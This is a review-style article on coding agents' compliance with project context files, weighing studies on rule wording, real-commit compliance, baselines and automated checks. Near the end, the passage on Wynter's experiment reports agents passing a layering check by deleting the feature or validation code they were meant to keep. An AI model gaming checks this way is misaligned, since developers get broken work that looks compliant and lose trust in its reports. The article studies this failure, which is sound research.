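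Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that agents overlook conditional rules because they must first judge whether the condition applies. But the direct version has the same condition, since it covers only functions that the agent adds or modifies. Another possible explanation is that the direct version and the version with a reason refer to "every" function, while the conditional and prohibitive versions refer to "a" function. An agent might read "a" as a looser demand, or be less prompted to check its functions one by one. That could matter a lot, because a single omission fails the session. The researchers acknowledge that they used only one sentence for each style, so they can't separate the effect of the style from that of the particular sentence.

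Huang and colleagues found no general difficulty with conditional rules. In Harness-IF, agents obeyed 79.7% of them, compared with 76.0% of plain commands and bans. But the conditional rules differed from the others in content as well as phrasing, so they may have been easier for other reasons. The advice to write "every" and be direct is easy to follow and fits the evidence, but that evidence will remain thin until someone repeats Tsuchida's test with several sentences per style.

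The prohibitive sentence is a requirement phrased as a double negative, since the agent still has to add something, so these results also don't show that bans are hard to follow. A real ban, such as one on Tailwind, requires the agent to leave something out. Real bans may backfire because they mention the unwanted thing. In just over a quarter of the failures that Rana studied, naming the forbidden word made the model more likely to say it. That can't explain the low scores here, because the sentence names the comment that the agent is supposed to write. In Harness-IF, agents broke real bans about as often as requirements.

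The cause of the large gap between the top and bottom halves of the table is unclear because the two Claude models ran only in Claude Code and the two open models only in qwen-code. The open models may be worse at following such rules, or qwen-code may present the context file in a way that makes the rule easier to miss. qwen-code did deliver the file to gpt-oss in at least some sessions, since gpt-oss complied in a fifth of sessions when given a reason for the rule. Running the open models in Claude Code, or the Claude models in qwen-code, would separate the two explanations. Comparisons within a harness don't have this problem, so the harness can't explain why Sonnet 5 was more sensitive to wording than Opus 5. However, one pair of models is not enough to show that weaker models are more sensitive in general.

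### Comparing the two sets of rates

Tsuchida's 78.0% for Opus 5 and McMillan's 82.0% for Opus 4.7 are not directly comparable, so they don't show that compliance fell. McMillan counted functions, while Tsuchida and colleagues counted sessions without a single omission. The session count is much stricter because one omission fails the whole session, just as one broken rule fails an all-rules test. By Tsuchida's standard, Sonnet 4.6 would score 34% over all of McMillan's tasks and less than 3% on the three longer ones. The studies also differ in programming language, models, tasks and the wording of the rule.

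The stricter count also helps explain why wording mattered here but not in Tang's experiment, where a compact header and full prose differed by only 0.3 points in compliance. If Opus 5 changed five functions in a typical session and its omissions were independent, its session rates of 78.0% and 64.2% would correspond to marking about 95% and 92% of individual functions. The 14-point gap in session rates would then come from a gap of less than 4 points in the rates for individual functions, which is not far outside the margin of error in Tang's comparison.

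Other differences probably matter more for Sonnet 5, whose 54-point range is too large for this explanation. Tang's rules left little room for wording to matter. The model also received them directly in the prompt and applied them to one short program, whereas the marker rule came at the end of a longer file and the agent had to keep following it at every function. Tang shortened the rules without changing what they required, while Tsuchida's sentences may have differed slightly in how strongly they demanded a comment on each function.

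*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) gives a clearer example of wording that changes the demand. It tested agents on regulations unrelated to programming, varying the strength of the verb and the level of enforcement. At the first enforcement level, Grok always complied when the verb was "expects" and never when it was "encourages". This is arguably a correct reading, since encouragement isn't an obligation. GPT-OSS always complied with all seven verbs, yet a model from the same family was very sensitive to wording in Tsuchida's experiment. Sensitivity to wording therefore seems to depend on the rule and setting as well as the model, so a phrasing that works for one agent needs to be tested on others.

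### Output format, persona and urgency

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, published in September 2026, tested three kinds of prompt wording that have nothing to do with any rule. The first told the model to return its code as plain text, JSON or XML (the last two are structured data formats). The second gave the model no persona, a developer persona or a senior Python expert persona. The third added no pressure, a request for care or a warning about a production emergency in which someone could lose their job. The researchers tested all 27 combinations on 164 short Python problems with five older OpenAI models, which produced 22,140 answers.

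The score was the share of programs that passed their tests, so it measures code reliability, not compliance. The interactions were strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which solved 73.8% of problems with the plain prompt. If the separate effects of JSON, the expert persona and the request for care added up, it would have solved 85.4%. With all three together, it solved 73.2%.

The paper calls this "super-additive degradation", but the combined prompt did almost exactly as well as the plain one. It only lost the improvement that each addition had seemed to offer. Some of that loss is to be expected, because two additions that help with the same problems can't help twice. By this measure, even GPT-4o-mini's best result, 84.8% with XML, the expert persona and the emergency warning, counts as degraded because the prediction was 87.8%.

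The two GPT-4.1 models varied by only 6 or 7 points across all 27 prompts. The reasoning model o3-mini passed 59.8% of problems with the plain prompt and about 88% with either structured format, which suggests a problem with its plain answers or with how the researchers extracted code from them.

A much larger experiment also gives reason to avoid adding pressure. In *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrote programming prompts using eight tactics that people use to persuade each other, such as flattery and offers of an exchange, and collected about 180,000 answers from five open models. Urgent, pressuring prompts tended to produce less correct and less secure code. A team that adds "this is critical" to its context file to improve compliance should check that its programs still work.

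### How well a marker represents other rules

A marker comment is useful for experiments because it has no purpose in the program. The agent can't produce it by habit, and misunderstanding the code can't explain its absence. But the marker is also unusual because if an agent leaves it out, the program still runs, the tests still pass and nothing in the code draws attention to the mistake.

Agents have to remember many engineering rules less often than the marker. An agent that must use PostgreSQL chooses it once, and its later code depends on that choice. Dente's agents rarely broke such rules. Other rules come up in every function or file, such as a required documentation format or a ban on database code in request handlers. The marker is a better guide to these, particularly to documentation rules, which an agent can likewise ignore without breaking the program. It is a poor guide to rules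 that require an agent to refrain from acting, such as the contribution bans that agents almost never obeyed in the experiment by Yang and colleagues.

*Precedent or Intent?* (2026) shows how much a single model's compliance rate can change with the rule. Agents had to extend a web interface while following a rule on the format of identifiers or replies, although all six existing parts of the interface did the opposite. Sonnet 4.6 followed the written rule in all 30 trials and gpt-6-sol in 29 of 30. Without guidance, neither model followed the required convention in any trial. When given a code example but no written rule, gpt-6-sol followed the convention every time, but Sonnet did so in only 8 of 30 trials. In a separate test, agents followed the rule in all 60 trials when it was in the request and in all 60 when it was in the context file.

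Sonnet 4.6 thus always obeyed the interface rule, even though it contradicted all the surrounding code, but left about a third of its functions unmarked in McMillan's experiment. The interface rule applied to one visible decision central to the task, while the marker rule required a small addition that the agent had to repeat, sometimes dozens of times. Real context files contain both kinds of rule. Voria and colleagues found that agents follow most instructions in these files either always or never, whereas Sonnet 4.6 followed the marker rule only part of the time.

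## Compliance with context files in real commits

Voria and colleagues examined work that agents had already done in public projects, whereas in most experiments so far researchers set the tasks and usually wrote the rules. Their study, published in November 2026, covers 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex made in 268 repositories. They matched each commit with the version of the context file in force at the time, 621 versions in all.

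The average instruction had a compliance rate of 59.8%, but few instructions were near that average. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every commit checked and 37.3% in none. These figures don't show what share of the instructions were effective or useless, partly because many of the checks were faulty and partly because nobody knows what the agents would have done without the instructions.

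### From 14,902 instructions to 2,053

Most instructions dropped out before anyone could check them:

| Stage | Instructions left |
|---|---|
| Candidate instructions in the context files | 14,902 |
| Explicit | 10,324 |
| Also actionable | 8,726 |
| Also observable in the changed files | 6,552 |
| With an accepted checking script | 4,123 |
| With at least one relevant commit | 2,053 |

A small language model, Qwen 3.5 9B, extracted and sorted the instructions, and one of the researchers reviewed the results for 84 of the files. The model found instructions reliably but labeled too many of them observable. In the reviewed sample, 27.7% of instructions met all three criteria, compared with 44.0% in the full set, so some of the 6,552 instructions probably can't be checked from a commit.

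The losses were heaviest among instructions about process, such as "run the linter", because following them leaves nothing in the files to check. Instructions about building and running the program made up 8.8% of the explicit and actionable instructions but 2.9% of the observable ones. The results therefore mostly concern code, tests and documentation.

For an instruction to write method names in camelCase, for example, the first model described a compliant commit as one in which every added or changed method name matches the camelCase pattern. A second model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, used that description to write ten candidate scripts for checking commits and, separately, ten test cases. Each test case was a pair of invented commits, one compliant (e.g. with `loadUser`) and one not (e.g. with `load_user`).

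Voria and colleagues then ran every script on every test case. They accepted a script if it passed at least two of the ten cases and at least one other script agreed with it on at least 60% of the cases it passed. They also used the test cases to decide which commits were relevant. For example, if the invented commits contained Java files, they ran the script on every real commit that touched a Java file while that version of the context file was in effect. An instruction with four relevant commits, three of which passed, would score 75%.

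Requiring only two of ten scripts to agree is a lenient standard. The researchers relaxed the original method, which required exact agreement, because this almost never happened in a pilot. Even so, for 1,006 instructions no script passed any test case. Among the accepted scripts, 589 agreed with only one other script, while for 825 instructions all ten scripts agreed.

The scripts also received whole files, before and after the commit, without a list of the changed lines. If a Java file already contained the name `load_user`, an agent that fixed one unrelated line could fail the camelCase check.

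### Always or never

Of the 2,053 instructions, agents followed 1,116 in every relevant commit, 766 in none, and 171 in only some. Part of this split comes from the small number of relevant commits per instruction. The median was three, and 540 instructions had only one, so they could only score 0% or 100%.

The small number of commits per instruction can't explain most of the 0% and 100% compliance scores. If agents had a 60% chance of obeying any instruction in any commit, independently, only 28% of instructions with three commits would score 0% or 100% (0.6³ + 0.4³), and about 9% of those with five. In the real data, 87.3% of instructions with at least three commits scored 0% or 100%, as did 86.2% of those with at least five.

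Faulty scripts are a more serious explanation, because a faulty script tends to make the same mistake on every commit. A researcher read 94 of the accepted scripts and found that only 67 (71.3%) correctly implemented their instruction. The most common fault was to treat an example as a requirement. If a context file illustrates a naming rule with `UserService`, a script might require that exact name and fail every commit without it. If the same share of the 2,053 scripts was faulty, about 590 instructions have unreliable scores. That is a lot compared with the 766 instructions that agents supposedly never followed, although some faulty scripts would have passed commits that broke the instruction.

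Other scripts pass commits too easily. Of the accepted scripts, 62.3% reported compliance when given a commit with no relevant files. Voria and colleagues tried to exclude such commits, but they filtered mainly by file type. A rule about database code in Python would be checked against every commit that touches a Python file, and a permissive script would pass those unrelated to databases.

The scoring also hides partial compliance, because one bad method name among twenty fails the whole commit. Scored this way, McMillan's agents would seem almost never to follow the marker rule in long sessions, even though they marked most of their functions.

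Permissive scripts make agents look more compliant than they are, while overly strict scripts and old violations in edited files make them look less compliant. Voria and colleagues call their non-compliance figure a lower bound, which takes only the permissive scripts into account. Elsewhere they acknowledge that they can't calculate the net effect.

Voria and colleagues' overall average may still be roughly right. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) turned the contributor documentation of twelve projects into 823 checks and ran four newer models on 500 tasks in two harnesses. Agents complied with 56.9% of the policies that applied. Reviewers accepted 87.2% of a sample of the checks, probably partly because a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, had written them. The two studies tested different policies, so their similar averages could be a coincidence.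 Still, the result makes it less likely that faulty scripts badly distorted Voria and colleagues' average, though it doesn't offer the same support for their split between always and never.

### Differences between categories and agents

These are the results for the categories with at least 40 instructions:

| Category | Instructions checked | Mean compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% |
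| Build | 48 | 67.5% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% |

Voria and colleagues compared every pair of categories, then repeated the comparison twice, first using only instructions with at least three relevant commits and then only those with at least five. Only the gap between implementation details and testing was significant in all three comparisons, and it was small. When one instruction is drawn at random from each category, the implementation instruction scores higher 15 percentage points more often than the testing instruction does. In the ANCHOR benchmark, agents also did worse on testing rules than on code style rules.

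Instructions about development process, such as commit messages and branches, at first scored significantly lower than three other categories. The differences were not significant under the stricter thresholds, but these left only 14 and 7 instructions, too few to detect anything but a very large gap.

The architecture figure of 38.2% is even less secure, because it did not differ significantly from that of any other category. With 40 instructions, changing a single one from never followed to always followed would raise the mean by 2.5 points. It would be a mistake to cite the figure as evidence that agents ignore architecture, especially since Dente's agents, which had an explicit layering rule in the prompt, appeared to break it rarely.

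The agents also differed:

| Agent | Instructions checked | Mean compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1,137 | 66.0% |
| Claude Code | 799 | 52.2% |
| OpenAI Codex | 117 | 51.2% |

Copilot's lead over Claude Code survived both stricter thresholds. Its lead over Codex did not, and Claude Code and Codex were practically equal.

This doesn't show that Copilot follows rules better, because the three agents worked in different repositories, under different rules and often in different programming languages. If Copilot's projects mainly have rules about naming conventions and Claude Code's mainly have rules about tests, Copilot will score higher even if both agents follow rules equally well. The table also compares products, each of which can run several models. The commits come from a dataset published in 2025, so the models behind them are old.

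The significance tests treat every instruction as independent, although many come from the same project. An instruction that stays in a file through several revisions also seems to be counted once per version, and repositories average more than two versions. A few projects with long, frequently edited files could therefore strongly influence the gaps between agents.

### What agents would have done anyway

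An instruction that agents always follow may have had no effect. A Java project that asks for camelCase method names would get them from almost any model, because that is the normal style in Java. The effect of an instruction is a difference between two rates:

effect = compliance with the instruction − compliance without it

Voria and colleagues measured how often commits complied with the instructions, but not how often they would have complied without them. They acknowledge this, and argue that explicit, actionable instructions tend to be specific to a project and so are less likely to match what a model does by default. That is probably true of some, but many explicit instructions ask for ordinary good practice. In marker experiments, the rate of compliance without the instruction is zero.

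The instructions that agents never followed are easier to interpret, because if the check is correct, the context file failed to produce the required behavior regardless of what the agents do by default.

In *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three inexpensive models 121 Python tasks and checked the results against each repository's norms. With no added guidance, the models complied with 57.6% to 65.6% of the norms, about the same as the average in real commits. The repositories still contained their own contribution guides, so this baseline still includes some instructions.

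The average combined two different rates. Compliance was 88% to 96% for norms about the program's behavior, such as keeping existing interfaces compatible, and 25% to 34% for norms about the rest of a contribution, such as adding tests or a changelog entry. When He and colleagues gave the models a list of norms extracted from the repository, compliance with the second kind rose by 8 to 15 percentage points, while compliance with the first hardly changed. A context file full of behavioral norms would therefore score high on compliance even if it had almost no effect on what the models did.

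The baseline can also be much lower. In *TellOnce*'s experiment on user preferences, agents satisfied 31.6% of the checks with no rules in the prompt and 55.0% with all of them. The preferences came from cases where users had corrected an agent, so agents were known to get them wrong.

At the other extreme, a rules file can't help if the problem never occurs. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four agents on small repositories with and without a rules file. In both conditions, the checkers found no real bugs of the kinds they looked for. But the file may have done some harm, because the share of hidden tests that passed fell from 98.2% to 90.9%, almost entirely due to a drop from 99.0% to 67.7% for Codex CLI. One rule called for idempotency keys, which let a server recognise a repeated request. On these tasks, it conflicted with another rule, which told agents to do exactly what the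 task specified. The other three agents put the task first.

Rules can also become unnecessary as models improve. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) replayed old agent mistakes from a personal repository on Claude Sonnet 5.5, with and without the fix that each mistake had prompted. The agent finished four of the five tasks, and in three of those four the mistake did not recur even without the fix. A study of compliance would have counted such rules as successes. There were only three runs per condition.

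### Removing the context file

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) compared agents with and without a context file. They collected 138 tasks from twelve Python repositories with developer-written context files. Four agents attempted each task once with no file, once with the developers' file and once with a model-written file. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. The agents also attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an older benchmark whose repositories have no developer-written context files.

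| Context file | Tasks | Change in success rate | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' | New set | +2.4% | 0.21 | about +19% |
| Model-written | New set | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
| Model-written | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |

None of the changes in success is statistically significant, though the developers' files may still raise it by a few points. Success was significantly higher with those files than with the model-written ones (p = 0.038).

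Success here means passing tests, so these results don't measure compliance with project rules. A team that requires uv, a Python package manager, doesn't expect it to fix more bugs. The records of the agents' actions are better evidence of compliance. Agents used uv 1.6 times per task when the context file named it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They used repository-specific tools 2.5 times per task when the file named them and fewer than 0.05 times when it didn't.

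Some of that contrast may reflect differences between projects, since a file is more likely to mention uv if the project already uses it. But on the same tasks, agents used more of these tools with a context file than without one. Agents almost never use an unusual tool without a context file, and mentioning it in the file makes a large difference. However, the figures only count how often agents used a tool. An agent could use uv once and then break the rule by installing the next package with something else.

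The extra cost comes partly from following instructions. With a context file, agents ran more tests, searched more and read more files. Most of the files contained overviews of the repository, but these did not help agents find the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep only instructions that an agent couldn't get from the project's other documents.

Agents may not look for those other documents, which is a reason to put important rules in the context file even if they exist elsewhere. Dang and colleagues told agents where to find the project's policies and asked them to look before starting, but agents searched for them in only 28.9% of runs. Putting the policies in a local file raised compliance by about 9 points on average.

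### Moving rules into automated checks

Voria and colleagues recommend that projects not rely on prose instructions alone. A linter can search the code for forbidden patterns. A commit hook is a script that the version-control program git runs before it accepts a commit, so it can reject a badly formatted message or run the linter. Continuous integration runs similar checks on a server whenever someone proposes a change, and the project can block the merge until they pass. Hooks and servers also help with instructions that leave no trace, such as running the linter, because they can run it on every change whether or not the agent did.

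They mainly argue that spot checks are unreliable when agents always follow some rules and never follow others, because a reviewer who checks the first kind learns nothing about the second. They also suggest moving rules about commits and branches into tooling first, but only tentatively, because the evidence for low compliance with those rules is weak. The case for a commit hook doesn't depend much on that evidence, since a reliable check that takes little effort is worth having even for a rule that agents follow 90% of the time.

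Sharma's experiment with GPT-5.2 on 300 bug-fixing tasks also tested enforcement directly. The agent received the context file alone, with reports of each violation from ContextCov's automated checks, or with review comments on its patch from Claude Opus 4.5. Both kinds of feedback allowed up to five rounds.

| Condition | Patches with no violation | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Context file alone | 67.0% | 53.0% |
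| Review by Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Automated checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The gain in compliance is partly circular, because the same checks that guided the agent's corrections also scored its final patches. Those checks raise false alarms, so some corrections probably fixed nothing. The gain in tasks solved isn't circular, since the benchmark's own tests measured it. Extra attempts alone are also unlikely to explain it, because the reviewed agent had the same number of rounds available but solved no more tasks than the agent with only the context file. However, the study used context files that a model generated from the projects' existing documentation, not ones that developers wrote for agents.

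Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, tested newer models on violations that were already in the code. The experiment used 25 pull requests with 31 planted defects, such as a data module that imports a web route. Agents either reviewed the change themselves or received reports from CodeAssure, a commercial checker, with the location of each problem and the goal of the repair. Each model had five runs per pull request. A run counted as a success if it fixed every defect, kept the feature and compiled:

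| Model | Alone | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% |

For architectural rules, which often can't be inferred from the code, agents working alone fixed the violation in 5 to 19 of 45 runs, depending on the model. With the checker, they fixed it in 35 to 45, though these counts may include runs where the code doesn't compile. The checker mattered more than the model. Sonnet with the checker succeeded in twice as many runs as Fable alone, at about a fifth of the cost. On pull requests with nothing wrong, agents working alone still changed the code in 66 of 75 runs, while agents with the checker, which reported no problems, changed nothing.

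CodeAssure, which Wynter's company sells, detected all 31 defects, so the experiment shows what happens when a project already has a check for the rule. Nine free analysis tools with their standard settings detected only 8. Installing a linter is therefore not enough, and someone has to add the project's own rules to it.

An agent can also satisfy a check by making a change nobody wanted. Fable, working alone, removed the new feature in 44 of 125 runs, which also removed the defect. With the checker's reports, it still did so in 17 runs. Wynter then turned on a check for deleted files, and the number fell to zero. That check missed deletions inside a file, and in two Python pull requests, agents satisfied a layering rule by deleting validation code. When the checker reported one of four broken function calls, Haiku fixed only that call in four of five runs, although it had fixed all four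 every time it worked alone.

Evidence from daily use is consistent with this but much more limited. In the repository that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi studied, agents repeatedly failed to update the number of skills stated in the documentation. A check for this mistake blocked it in every run, and the mistake returned when the check was absent. But each new check covered only one kind of outdated documentation, and another kind appeared within nine days. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) reports that agents never exceeded an iteration limit when the software enforced it, whereas one agent reached 67 iterations when a limit of 30 was stated only in the prompt. The two setups used different agent software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of enforcement.

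Not every rule can be turned into an automated check. Of the observable instructions that Voria and colleagues found, 62.9% yielded an accepted script. The rate was 72.5% for architecture instructions but 48.5% for security. A wrong script does more damage in a commit hook than in a study, because it blocks correct work and may lead an agent to rewrite good code until the check passes. Voria and colleagues, who found nearly three in ten of their scripts wrong, advise developers to review generated checks before using them for enforcement. Reviewers rejected about one in eight of even the better checks that Dang and colleagues produced.
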